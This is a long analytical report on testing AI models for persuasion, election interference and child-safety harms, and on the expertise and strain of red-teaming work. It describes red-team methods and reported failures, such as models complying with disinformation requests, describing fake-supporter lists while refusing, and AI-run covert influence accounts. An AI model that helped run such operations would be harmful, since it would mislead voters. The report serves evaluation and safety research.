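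Some evaluators count how often a model tries to persuade a user, instead of measuring whether it succeeds. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) does this with simulated conversations and automated graders. It found that many leading models tried to persuade even when the task was to promote terrorism or human trafficking. A model should not try at all on subjects like these, so evaluators do not need to know how persuasive it is. The count is much less useful for tax policy, where the user may have wanted the model to try.

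### Paid volunteers and small stakes

The most common objection to the human experiments is that researchers pay the participants to engage. Participants in the *Science* study could have left after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so they seem to have been interested. But people who join a survey differ from people scrolling through their phones, and Hackenburg and colleagues admit that long political conversations may be hard to achieve outside a study. The total effect depends heavily on how many people have such conversations. Suppose a chatbot moves people by 12 points but only 1% of voters finish a conversation with it, while a leaflet moves people by 1 point and 30% of voters read it. Averaged over all voters, the chatbot has an effect of 0.12 points and the leaflet 0.3.

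Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that such politeness would be unlikely to last ten months. That is a good reason to think the remaining 1.9 points were real, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was. The petition is better evidence, because people are less likely to give their name and email address just to be polite.

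The stakes in these experiments are low, and a person who gives away 40 pence of a bonus might never give away her savings. DeepMind's researchers reply that it would be unethical to cause serious harm in an experiment, and that small individual harms can add up across a population. The first point explains why the evidence is limited but does not strengthen it. King says that DeepMind is looking for ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations, such as conversations about deeply held personal beliefs. Other researchers have measured effects on voters' preferences between candidates, where both the stakes and the ethical problems are greater.

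The conversations are also short, typically about 7 to 14 minutes, and most participants have never talked to their conversation partner before. In contrast, a lonely person may talk to a companion app every evening for a year. The effects of repeated conversations could accumulate, or people could become harder to persuade as they learn how the model tends to respond. These experiments can't show which is more likely.

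Finally, there is the question of whether researchers should manipulate people at all. DeepMind's participants agreed to take part without knowing that the charities and investment funds were fake. An ethics board chaired by independent academics supervised the study, and afterwards participants had to watch a video explaining the deception and take a quiz on it. These safeguards seem adequate for an invented supplement, but less clearly so for real political issues, where a participant may remember a false claim long after forgetting the correction. The ten-month follow-up is useful evidence that persuasion can last, but it also means an experiment slightly changed some people's politics for most of a year.

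The UK's AI Security Institute does not allow researchers to share most of the conversations from the contest with human persuaders, both because they contain personal information and because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model. The second concern is realistic, since the *Science* study had already trained models on its own conversations in this way. But the restriction leaves outside researchers with 24 example conversations and summary measures, so they cannot fully check how the automated fact-checker judged the rest.

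## Testing for election interference

Persuasion experiments cover only part of election interference. An influence operation also has to find an audience, and it can mislead voters without making an argument, for example by spreading a false voting date.

### The parts of an influence operation

Suppose a group wants fewer people to vote in one district of a city. It first plans whom to discourage and which local grievances to exploit. It then creates content, such as posts, pictures and fake news articles, and sets up false accounts that pass for local residents. Next, it distributes the content to the voters it chose. The operation succeeds only if those voters respond by staying at home.

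Planning and content are the easiest parts of election interference to test, because testers can ask a model for a plan or a post and read the result, though only someone who knows the district can judge whether the plan would work. False accounts and distribution are harder to test because they depend on social media companies, which delete accounts and decide which posts people see. Testers can simulate a social network, but they do not know exactly how the real ones detect fake accounts.

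Measuring how audiences respond requires human participants. As a substitute, Shanghai AI Lab has tested whether models can sway a simulated voter in a randomly chosen direction. Nearly every model succeeded more than half the time. But OpenAI's o4-mini played the voter in every conversation, so the result may mainly reflect how easy o4-mini is to persuade.

### Answers about voting

A chatbot can stop someone from voting by giving the wrong deadline, even when no influence operation is involved. In 2024 the non-profit newsrooms Proof News and Factchequeado tested five leading models on questions an Arizona voter might ask. More than half of the answers in Spanish contained errors, compared with 43% in English. Those models are long out of date, but comparing languages is still a good design, because a developer that tested only in English would have missed the higher error rate in Spanish.

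Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a narrower test. Staff wrote more than 200 questions about the US midterms, each in three versions, and checked whether Claude searched the web. Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. Without a search, the models answer from their training data, which may predate the final list of candidates. Searching makes an up-to-date answer more likely, but the test did not measure whether the answers were right.

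Developers also direct voters to better sources. Claude shows a banner linking to TurboVote, a service of the non-partisan organisation Democracy Works, and Anthropic planned a similar banner for Brazil. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), ChatGPT now includes voting information that Democracy Works compiles with state and local officials. This information is available in several languages but covers only the United States. Elsewhere ChatGPT relies on web search, so voters in a small country get less protection, and the model probably also has less information about their elections.

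A fuller accuracy test would have a list of questions for each place and language, with answers approved by election officials and an expiry date for each answer. Testers should publish the worst local result as well as the average, because a model that answered every question correctly in 49 American states and none in the fiftieth would still average 98%.

### Willingness to write disinformation

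Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, tested the content stage in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Their test set, DisElect, had 2,200 requests for material that a disinformation operation might use in the UK and 50 harmless requests about elections. Most of the 13 models broadly complied with the harmful requests. The few that refused also refused harmless requests, apparently because they had learned to avoid the subject of elections rather than deception.

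The researchers then asked 2,340 people to judge whether a person or a model had written pieces of content. Text from almost every model released since 2022 passed for human writing more than half the time, and text from some models passed more often than text people had written.

That second test is no longer very informative, because models several generations old already passed it. Software is not much better than human readers at detecting AI-generated content. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, reports that even the best detectors have extremely high error rates.

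Refusal tests have the same weakness here as they do for persuasion. Rescorla explains that often neither the request nor the content reveals disinformation, because the deception lies in presenting the content as true. OpenAI's rules are hard to test for a similar reason. The company bans large-scale campaign messages for or against a candidate, even honest ones, but lets campaigns use ChatGPT for internal briefings and everyday writing. A single request does not show how many voters will receive the result, so a developer has to monitor an account over time to find violations.

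### Developers' election tests

Anthropic has tested for election misuse since 2023. Its *Preparing for global elections in 2024* calls the method "Policy Vulnerability Testing", which is red teaming aimed at the company's own usage rules. In the process Anthropic described later in 2024, experts on an election first question the model by hand. Staff turn the weaknesses these experts find into a larger automated test, which measures how common each problem is. They then change the model or its instructions and run the test again to see whether the change worked.

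The current version has 300 harmful and 300 legitimate requests, which Anthropic based on patterns in real use. When tested through the bare programming interface, Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of the harmful requests, equivalent to one failure in 300, and refused none of the legitimate ones. It had no failures on the consumer website, though by the rule of three, 300 requests without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1%. The combination of scores is still much better than what Williams and colleagues found in 2024, when models that refused harmful requests tended to refuse harmless ones too.

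The model did less well in simulated election conversations, behaving appropriately in 90% of them on the bare interface (±5 points) and 88% on the website (±6 points). The website's standing instructions made no clear difference, although they had helped a lot in the child-safety conversations. Anthropic could probably improve the results with instructions written for election misuse.

An automated grader could easily miss some of the failures. In one conversation, a user repeatedly asked for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but in its refusals it described how to construct such a list. A grader that looked only for a refusal would have passed this answer. Another user asked the model to write a novel scene in which a caller lies about polling locations. The model wrote the scene but left out the words of the call, which could have been used just as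 well outside the novel.

These tests are voluntary, and few companies have published comparable plans. Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic plan to handle the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found no statement about generative AI in the midterms from any other major platform. OpenAI's own account describes its rules and voter information but gives no scores for election misuse.

### Agents that run a campaign

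Anthropic tests whether an agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a long task, can run a whole operation. Its two tiers for harmful manipulation depend partly on how much of the work the model takes over. A model reaches the lower tier if it can automate more than half of the "infrastructure steps" of a campaign that would normally need several sophisticated actors. To reach the upper tier, it must run the operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and also win people's trust and change their beliefs over a long period.

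In the test, the model gets simulated social media platforms and tools for managing accounts, posting and tracking results. It has to run a campaign lasting several simulated weeks. The software bans some accounts and limits how often others can post, which tests whether the model adapts. Anthropic runs each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty, which differ in the number of false identities, the number of platforms and the length of the campaign. It reports the median score at the hardest level.

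Models have quickly become better at election interference tasks. In April 2026, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks in an earlier version of the test, and Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction. In July, Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be well below the level needed to run an operation autonomously. On the current test, Opus 5 scored 23.5 out of 32 for voter suppression and 26.0 for stirring up social divisions. Mythos 5.1, released in September, scored close to the maximum on both. All of these scores come from helpful-only copies, and the finished models refused the tasks.

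The percentage tiers are harder to apply than they look. If a person makes 50 of a campaign's 1,000 decisions, human oversight is only 5%, but those 50 might include every decision about whom to target and when to stop. Counting steps has the same weakness. If a model automates nine of ten steps but the remaining step takes 70% of the effort, the model has taken over only 30% of the work. Evaluators could instead record the hours and money that a human team would save.

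Anthropic is developing a more realistic test. One improvement would be to have fraud teams from real social media companies defend the simulated platforms. They know which fake accounts avoid removal in practice, and they could respond to the agent's tactics as they do to human operators' tactics.

### Conversations about candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring how people respond in a real election. Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, voters each had a short conversation with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random.

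In the United States, the model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale of preference. The model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The effect was smaller in the United States probably because Americans had already made up their minds about two very well-known candidates. As in DeepMind's study, results from one country would not have predicted results in the others well.

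Lin and colleagues point out that these effects are larger than researchers usually find for video advertisements. However, an average shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides. About a third of the effect lasted more than a month, which would leave a shift of roughly 1.3 points from the pro-Harris model.

The models made inaccurate claims even when the researchers told them to be truthful, and they made more when arguing for right-wing candidates. Vargiu and Nai (2025) conclude in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models know. Testers should therefore check accuracy separately for each candidate, because an average could hide that a model misinforms voters mainly in favor of one candidate.

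Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political environments. In a field experiment, researchers could invite randomly chosen voters to talk to a chatbot and then check public records to see who voted, though not for whom, because the ballot is secret. They would also risk changing the result of a real election, which is a good reason to limit such trials to neutral encouragement to vote.

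### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a voter has to receive a message before accepting it. The researchers began with two experiments on 10,465 people. In one, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points. About five points remained five weeks later. In the other, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements on three issues.

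This seems to conflict with Lin and colleagues' finding, but Lin's team compared their chatbots with advertisements from earlier studies, while Chen's team randomly assigned people to one or the other. Chen's comparison is fairer, although it covers policies and not candidates. Chen and colleagues also found that a chatbot claiming to be human was no more persuasive than one that said it was an AI, so whether the text passes for human may not matter much for persuasion by conversation.

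To estimate the real cost, they divided the price of reaching one person by the share of those people who would still be persuaded weeks later:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached ÷ share persuaded

For video advertisements, they used a price of $50 per 1,000 viewings, or $0.05 each. People in an experiment have to watch the video, so its effect on a distracted viewer at home should be much smaller. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the effect would survive and used the lowest answer, 1%. The share persuaded then falls from 5% to 0.05%:

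$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100

For the chatbot, they bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to it. They spent $199.74 and got 55 conversations, which comes to $3.68 each after adding $0.05 for running the model:

$3.68 ÷ 0.05 ≈ $74

Offering people a dollar to take part lowered the cost per persuaded voter to $53. The cost was $48 through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money.

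The arithmetic is right, but the comparison favours the chatbot, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. They kept only 1% of the video's experimental effect but all of the chatbot's. The table applies the same discount to both in three cases, using the experts' lowest answer, their median answer and no discount.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Video advertisement | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
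| 1% | $100 | $4,780–$7,360 |
| 14% | $7 | $341–$526 |
| 100% | $1 | $48–$74 |

The published comparison uses the top figure for the video ad and the bottom figures for the chatbot. If both lose the same share of their effect, the chatbot costs between 48 and 74 times as much. Assuming equal losses probably understates the chatbot's relative effect, because people who choose to have a conversation are more attentive than people waiting for a video to end. But even if the chatbot kept its full effect, the video ad would be cheaper as long as it kept more than about 2% of its own, and the median expert expected it to keep 14%.

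The answer also depends on how many people the chatbot can reach. Prolific is the cheapest way to find people to talk to a chatbot, but it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Persuading 5% of them would change 5,500 people's minds nationwide. In a state with 3% of those users, the same rate would change 165, too few to matter except in a very close race.

The Meta advertisement could reach far more people. Of the 8,253 who saw the paid version, 73 (just under 0.9%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Shown to 130 million adults, it would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and persuade 57,000 people. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000. Chen and colleagues conclude that ordinary advertising is much easier to scale. Their figures support this less strongly than one might expect, because for every 100,000 people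 who see the advertisement, the Meta campaign persuades about 44 and the YouTube campaign 50. The $53 estimate is also slightly inconsistent with the estimate of reach, because it counts anyone who wrote a single message, while the estimate of reach requires two. Requiring two messages for both raises the cost to about $73.

All these figures measure support for a policy, not votes. They could be useful for comparing methods, but a developer should not treat $74 as the price of a vote.

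### Is distribution the bottleneck?

According to the marginal-risk argument about disinformation, finding an audience is harder than writing for one. If writing takes up 10% of an operation's budget and a model does it for free, the operation saves only 10%. Chen and colleagues' advertisement supports this view, since more than 99% of the people who saw it did not have even a short conversation, although it offered them a dollar. If the argument is right, testing whether a model can write excellent propaganda only measures its ability to do a task that was already cheap.

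The argument is weaker for chatbots because people now come to them of their own accord. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of 121 million daily users for six leading chatbots in March 2025. A company that controls a popular chatbot does not have to buy an audience, so if it secretly instructed the chatbot to favour a policy, it would pay only the running cost. On Chen and colleagues' assumptions, that is $0.05 ÷ 0.05, or $1 per persuaded person.

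Developers already do some testing for election interference. Anthropic gives its models 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political positions and checks whether they treat both sides equally well. Mythos 5.1 did so in 98.3% of pairs on the bare interface, up from 94.9% for its predecessor. But the test covers the model as Anthropic supplies it, and another business could add hidden instructions, so an outside auditor would have to test the finished product.

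Agents also weaken the bottleneck argument, because they do some of the distribution, but they cannot create more attention. If ten operations each use agents to post ten times as much, readers have no more time to read the posts, and platforms have more suspicious behaviour to detect. The argument therefore seems right about mass posting by outsiders but much weaker for chatbots that people already trust.

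### Operations that developers and governments disrupted

Reports from developers and governments allow a rough check on these predictions. In May 2024, OpenAI described five covert operations that had used its models, mostly to write and translate posts and comments. It rated them on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, and none scored above two. That July, the US Justice Department announced action against 968 X accounts in a Russian network that had used AI to create fictitious people, many of them supposedly American. In September 2024, US intelligence officials said that AI was speeding up foreign influence operations but had not yet transformed them.

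A case Anthropic reported in 2025 looks more like the company's later tests of agents. A commercial operator used Claude to manage more than 100 false accounts and to decide when each should comment, like or share. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. The operator seems to have preferred steady contact to a large audience, so counting views would have missed much of what it was trying to do.

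The tests correctly predicted that operations would use models to produce content, and later to run accounts. The low scores for spread also fit the argument that distribution is the bottleneck. But the reports cover only detected operations, which may be the clumsier ones, and miss most use of open-weight models. A post with few likes may still have changed somebody's mind.

The companies' public plans for the 2026 midterms contain little that can be compared with the test scores. In its update of 20 October, two weeks before the vote, OpenAI said that its teams investigate covert operations and that it has published reports on them since February 2024. Neither this update nor Anthropic's from April gives the number of operations stopped during the campaign. A useful report would state how many operations the company found, which of the five parts each used AI for, and how many real people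 each reached. Evaluators could then see whether operators had to change their methods when the model refused or just switched to another model.

### Why election tests expire

The correct answers to an election test change as candidates withdraw, courts alter the rules a few weeks before the vote, and officials move polling stations. Most of Anthropic's questions about the midterms stopped being useful on election day, 3 November 2026. The answers to a virology test stay correct for a long time because a virus grows under the same conditions every year, so the test becomes less useful mainly when models start to get everything right.

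The need for local knowledge limits how far testers can reuse the rest of these methods. DisElect was written for British politics, and translating it into Portuguese would not make it a test for Brazil. A false story works because it fits what people in a particular place already suspect, and a grader from elsewhere may not recognise the insult or old grievance behind it. Disinformation researchers in London and São Paulo therefore need different examples, although biologists in both cities can use the same laboratory protocol.

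A safeguard test should also measure how quickly a company's staff respond, preferably in a rehearsal during the last weeks of a campaign. A false claim that a polling station has closed does little harm months before the vote but could keep people at home on election day. Taking 24 hours to review a suspicious account may therefore be fast enough for most of the year but too slow on the eve of the vote.

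Developers can keep the scoring rules, the simulated platforms and the outline of each conversation, and fill in new names, dates and rumours for every election. Each update takes local work, so a company whose chatbot is available in 100 countries may not do it for all of them. It could reasonably start with countries where many people use its product, the race is close and voters have few other reliable sources of information. Countries that meet the last criterion are easy to neglect because they often bring in the least revenue.

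## The expertise testers need and the strain of the work

Election tests need people with local knowledge, and tests for child exploitation and manipulation need their own specialists. The Frontier Model Forum advises bringing in subject experts throughout a safety test, from designing it to improving the safeguards afterwards.

### What experts do at each step

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its chatbot would help an adult groom a child. An investigator or hotline analyst who has read offenders' real conversations helps write the threat model, because she knows which tasks offenders might hand to a chatbot. A child-protection specialist turns the threat model into scenarios and removes those that would never happen. Graders need to recognise an answer that would be useful to an offender even if its wording is innocent. After scoring, somebody has to decide whether ten failures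 all come from the same weakness. A lawyer approves the plan before testing and decides what staff must do with any illegal output.

The other harms need different people for the same steps.

| Step | Child exploitation | Manipulation | Elections | Weapons and cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Investigators, hotline analysts | Psychologists, fraud investigators | Regional analysts, platform investigators | Biologists, security researchers, intelligence staff |
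| Scenarios | Child-protection specialists, survivors | Persuasion researchers | Native speakers, local journalists | Biologists, security researchers |
| Grading | Child-protection specialists, clinicians | Psychologists, people in experiments | Election officials, native speakers | Biologists, security researchers |
| Interpretation | Investigators, clinicians | Statisticians, psychologists | Regional analysts | Biosecurity and security specialists |
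| Legal handling | Criminal lawyers, hotlines, police | Research ethics boards | Election lawyers | Biosafety officers, lawyers |

Clinicians can judge whether an answer to a distressed child is safe. Survivors know how an offender's messages seemed to them as children, and what kind of reply might have persuaded them to tell someone. Kale and colleagues also want developers to ask survivors what they think of training data that may still contain pictures of their abuse after an incomplete clean-up.

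In election testing, an official can confirm a polling date, but understanding what a slogan implies takes a native speaker. Ofcom describes an exercise in which the safety company ActiveFence had specialists write more than 20,000 prompts in seven languages. The Bengali prompts on hate speech used the phrases of Bangladeshi nationalists hostile to Hindus.

The Technology Coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), a guide from the technology industry's child-protection body, also calls on specialists to help companies decide which risks they may test directly and which they must test through lawful stand-ins. The guide tells companies to report any illegal image their tests produce to NCMEC or another relevant authority. The Technology Coalition has written a standard form for these reports so that police know there is no ordinary suspect or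 victim to look for.

Interpreting test results takes specialists, partly because good testing makes a product look worse. According to the guide, a rise in failures may mean only that the testers have become better at finding them. The guide also compares 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts, a failure rate of 50%, with 500 in 10 million, a rate of 0.005%. A headline might report only the 500 harmful outputs and leave out the number of attempts.

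Thorn offers developers red-teaming sessions with its own specialists. According to Thorn's promotional page, *The Importance of Child Safety Red Teaming for Your AI Company*, the specialists look for ways to misuse a model for child sexual abuse, including extortion and the mass production of grooming conversations. On the same page, an OpenAI manager praises Thorn for knowing both child safety and AI. That combination is unusual, but the praise doesn't show what Thorn's staff find that OpenAI's own testers would miss.

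### How much of the work specialists do

Ofcom estimated that a hypothetical test of whether a chatbot produces content promoting eating disorders would take 143 person-days of staff time. Technologists would work 72 of those days, an AI specialist 38 and a specialist in the harm 33. The harm specialist would take part in every stage except the run, when software sends 10,000 prompts to the chatbot.

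Leaving the specialist out of the run saves money and makes sense if the prompts are fixed. But red teamers are supposed to change course when an answer is surprising, and the technologists running the test may not notice when one is. It might be better for the specialist to spend a few of her ten days of analysis working beside them during the run.

### Supply, pay and access to evidence

Little is public about what specialists earn for this work. Ofcom reports that OpenAI apparently paid about $100 an hour to the 50 experts who tested GPT-4, and that Anthropic paid crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks, $15–20 an hour. The figures are several years old and do not separate child safety from other subjects, so they can't show whether a child-protection specialist earns less per hour than a virologist.

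Biologists and security researchers are easier to find than people who know how child abusers behave. Universities train biologists in large numbers, and security researchers can practise lawfully on their own computers and sell what they find. When Snap, the company behind Snapchat, paid outside hackers for each flaw in its image tools, many of them knew little about AI but still got past the filters through creativity and persistence, which surprised Snap's staff. People who know how child abusers behave mostly work for police forces, hotlines and charities, where they already have more cases than they can handle. *Diagnostic Features for Human Categorisation of Adult and Child Faces* reports that specialist police analysts in the UK decide whether a suspect's images show a child and are indecent. One British research project, described in *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying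 Child Sexual Abuse Material*, had so many images to code that four police employees had to join its analyst. A developer that hired many such people could slow down investigations that protect real children.

Governments can vet a scientist and then show her secret assessments of weapons threats. Kale and colleagues point out that access to child abuse material depends on the legal role of a person's employer, not on clearance level, so a former police analyst who joins an AI company loses the access that made her an expert.

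The evidence that remains may be misleading. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) notes that recent research on preventing grooming has relied mainly on chats from internet stings, in which an adult pretends to be the child. Real victims write differently from decoys and police officers. Specialists who assessed *StagePilot* (2026), which simulates grooming conversations for research, found short excerpts believable but thought the conversations moved faster and more linearly than real ones. A developer that tested its safeguards on such conversations might not learn whether they work against a patient offender.

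Specialists in persuasion and elections have more data to work with. Persuasion researchers can collect their own data from volunteers, and election analysts can read public posts, although only the platforms can see who controls an account.

### A grading rule before and after a specialist reads it

Imagine a benchmark in which a 15-year-old boy tells a chatbot that somebody online has a sexual picture of him and is demanding money. A generalist might write this rule:

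*The answer passes if it is kind, does not blame the boy, tells him not to pay and tells him to end contact.*

The chatbot's answer passes under the rule. It warmly tells him that this is not his fault, and advises him not to pay, to block the account and to delete the whole conversation so that he can put it behind him.

A specialist in online exploitation would fail it. The conversation may be the best evidence of who the offender is, and the boy has just received advice to destroy it. The answer also leaves him to cope alone, which is what the offender wants. She would add two conditions:

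*The answer fails if it tells the boy to delete messages before he has reported them, or if it does not direct him to a person or service that can help.*

Once she has written this down, a generalist or an automated grader can apply it thousands of times. *CAREBench* uses a rule like this. Models often decline a harmful request and then offer a "safer" alternative that an offender could use just as well, so the researchers set the pass mark to fail such answers. They also told the automated graders to give no credit for a fictional or professional excuse if the answer is still useful for harm.

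Developers can also write down much other expertise, including policies, general patterns of offending and instructions for automated testers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) gives an example instruction that casts a model as a "proficient red teaming engineer" and supplies it with principles and examples, and a specialist could write those principles. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) offers some evidence that written expertise works. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped set criteria for answers to users with symptoms of psychosis, and the human raters who applied the criteria reached substantial agreement. The paper leaves the use of specialists as raters for later work.

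Nobody can write a rule for something they haven't thought of, so a specialist needs to be present when offenders change their vocabulary, an odd answer is worth pursuing, or two good rules conflict. The specialist also needs to reread the rules from time to time. The practitioners in the Edinburgh study, for instance, knew from their cases how far single-prompt tests differ from real offending.

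### Does expertise change the results?

There is little direct evidence on how much expertise testers need. No public experiment on child exploitation, manipulation or elections appears to have given specialists and lay people the same model and the same number of hours, then compared what they found.

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) provides some indirect evidence from Anthropic's early work with 324 crowdworkers. Some workers wrote attacks that only a specialist could evaluate, and the researchers were unsure whether the workers had the necessary knowledge. The researchers' own informal attempts also found successful types of attack that were missing from the published dataset. This suggests that knowledge helps, but the researchers knew about the model and not necessarily about the harms.

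Lay graders can also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings for the same dangerous content shifted by up to 100 points when only the wording changed. It suggests using expert review to find subjects ordinary raters know too little about, which seems sensible as long as the experts agree.

They may not. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three certified psychiatrists to grade 360 AI answers about mental health on eight qualities, such as empathy and potential harm. The psychiatrists had a detailed scoring guide and trained together for 90 minutes. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly:

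ICC = variation between answers ÷ (variation between answers + variation between graders + error)

A value of 1 would mean that all the variation in scores came from real differences between the answers. Values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The values for the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and the value for all the ratings together was 0.269. Answers about suicide and self-harm caused some of the greatest disagreement.

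These figures probably make the disagreement look worse than it was. The ICC falls when the answers are similar in quality, because graders then have few real differences to agree about. The psychiatrists' scores were on average only about half a point from their shared mean on a five-point scale.

Similar answers cannot explain the worst result, which was for "boundaries", or how clearly an answer acknowledged the limits of AI. One psychiatrist gave a high mark only if the model said outright that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if the model did not pose as a therapist and recommended professional help. Of the 170 answers that the more lenient psychiatrist scored 4, the stricter one scored 163 as 2. Averaging those scores would give 3, which neither thought right. More training would not have settled this, because they disagreed about what an AI ought to do. The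 developer has to choose one standard, write it into the rule and explain the choice.

*CAREBench* chose graders to suit each type of harm. A clinical psychologist graded answers on mental illness and emotional dependency, a practitioner from a children's advocacy centre helped calibrate the grooming categories, and 30 parents judged most of the rest. When a second parent graded answers to 30 of the prompts, the two parents agreed 78% of the time (Cohen's kappa of about 0.52).

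A panel of three AI models had an agreement score of 0.55 with the parents, about the same as the parents had with each other. But the researchers had tuned the panel to match human judgements, and parents are not specialists in how offenders work. Because there was only one psychologist and one practitioner, the researchers could not measure whether a second specialist would have graded differently, and Jafari and colleagues' results suggest that one might have.

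Automated graders also disagree with clinicians in ways that are hard to correct. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) found that automated scores broadly tracked human ratings but were inflated. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that the most common disagreement, about 46 of 232, was the AI rating something as having a high potential for harm when a clinician rated it as best practice. Because one grader was too generous and the other often too harsh, a developer cannot correct automated scores by subtracting the same amount from every score.

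A large developer could easily pay two specialists to grade the same sample separately and publish how often they agreed, so cost doesn't justify skipping this check. The human graders in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* needed about 80 to 170 hours to review 1,000 conversations, each with ten possible replies. At OpenAI's reported rate of $100 an hour, that would cost between $8,000 and $17,000.

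### The strain of playing an offender

Most of what researchers know about the effects of this work comes from content moderators, who review what users post. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, about a third of moderators had seen child sexual abuse material. Those who saw distressing content every day reported more psychological distress and more secondary trauma, the symptoms people can develop from witnessing other people's suffering. They differed from moderators who saw it weekly or monthly almost as much as from those who saw it less often. If exposure causes the distress, making exposure less frequent than daily may matter more than eliminating what remains. But the moderators themselves judged what was distressing, and people who are already unwell may find more content distressing.

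Red teamers have to think like offenders and write the requests that produce the harmful answers they then read. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares this with acting, and describes actors who had nightmares about their characters' experiences or began to take their characters' thoughts for their own. Knowing that the other party is a machine only partly protects red teamers. In an experiment the paper cites, people who gave simulated electric shocks to a virtual woman showed physical signs of stress even when she communicated only by text, though the effect was weaker than when they could see and hear her.

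Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *AURA*, surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or tested AI, and interviewed 22. They found that people who were better at red teaming could feel worse about themselves, because they had made the model produce something harmful. One participant described the job as "scarring [their] brain for money". The red teamers dealt with harmful content for a median of 15 hours a week, while most people in the survey did so for 30 to 40, so hours alone are a poor measure of the strain.

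Only nine of the people surveyed were red teamers, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average across the whole group. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects of the work. Kale and colleagues say it is still unclear how AI-generated abuse imagery affects red teamers, and companies may have little incentive to take part in studies that could find out.

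### Protecting testers

Some protections change what testers see. Snap's testing platform blurred explicit images until a tester chose to reveal them. Moderators also use black-and-white filters and tools that hide faces. Zhang and colleagues found that people who worked with harmful content for longer stretches considered blurring images and blocking faces more useful. But one participant needed to see pictures unfiltered to understand their context, so testers should be able to adjust the tools.

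Others limit how long testers do this work. An interviewee told Ofcom that red teamers often reach a "saturation point" after 20 hours of reviewing content. If so, the 80 to 170 hours of grading above would need four to nine people. Pendse and colleagues recommend giving each tester a mix of subjects, as social work managers do with cases. A tester who changes subject every few weeks may never learn one well, but one who stays may become hardened to harmful content, which a participant in *AURA* said can cloud a person's judgement.

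Testers can also put some distance between themselves and the role. Pendse and colleagues suggest adapting actors' routines for leaving a character behind, for example by using a separate computer profile for red teaming and talking afterwards about how the role felt. One red teamer in *AURA* liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it meant not having to invent them. These ideas are plausible, but most come from other professions, and nobody has shown how well they work for AI testers.

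All 67 people in the *AURA* survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One person found work therapy a waste because the sessions excluded problems outside work, while another valued group sessions because they showed that colleagues felt the same way. A single telephone helpline is probably not enough support for an employer to offer.

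### What automation loses

Automation can spare people much of the work. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found that automated attacks generally did better on tasks requiring systematic searching, while people sometimes did better on tasks requiring creative reasoning. None of the tasks involved child exploitation, manipulation or elections. The Technology Coalition describes a similar division for child safety, in which automated tests give wider coverage and people are more likely to find an entirely new way around a safeguard.

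Automation can also concentrate a tester's exposure to harmful material. Suppose software runs 50,000 conversations and flags 2% of them as harmful. A specialist then has only 1,000 to read, but they are the worst ones, with few harmless exchanges to give her a rest. She could instead read a random sample of the flagged conversations and a few that passed, which would reduce her exposure and catch some of the conversations the software wrongly flagged or wrongly passed.

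Automation could also lead to a loss of skill. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that automation should support human testers and leave them room to develop their expertise. If software does all the routine testing, newcomers won't get the practice they need to become the specialists who write the next set of rules.

### Who does the work, and on what terms

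Developers divide this work among their own staff, outside specialists, contractors and crowdworkers. Of the people surveyed for *AURA*, 78% were full-time employees, but the researchers recruited them through companies and personal contacts, so they may have missed many people in less secure jobs. Pendse and colleagues note that some red teams work on contract and that confidentiality agreements discourage testers from talking about their work, though testers may still be free to discuss how it made them feel. Pendse and colleagues propose a professional association, modelled on actors' unions, through which testers from different companies could support one another and bargain over working conditions.

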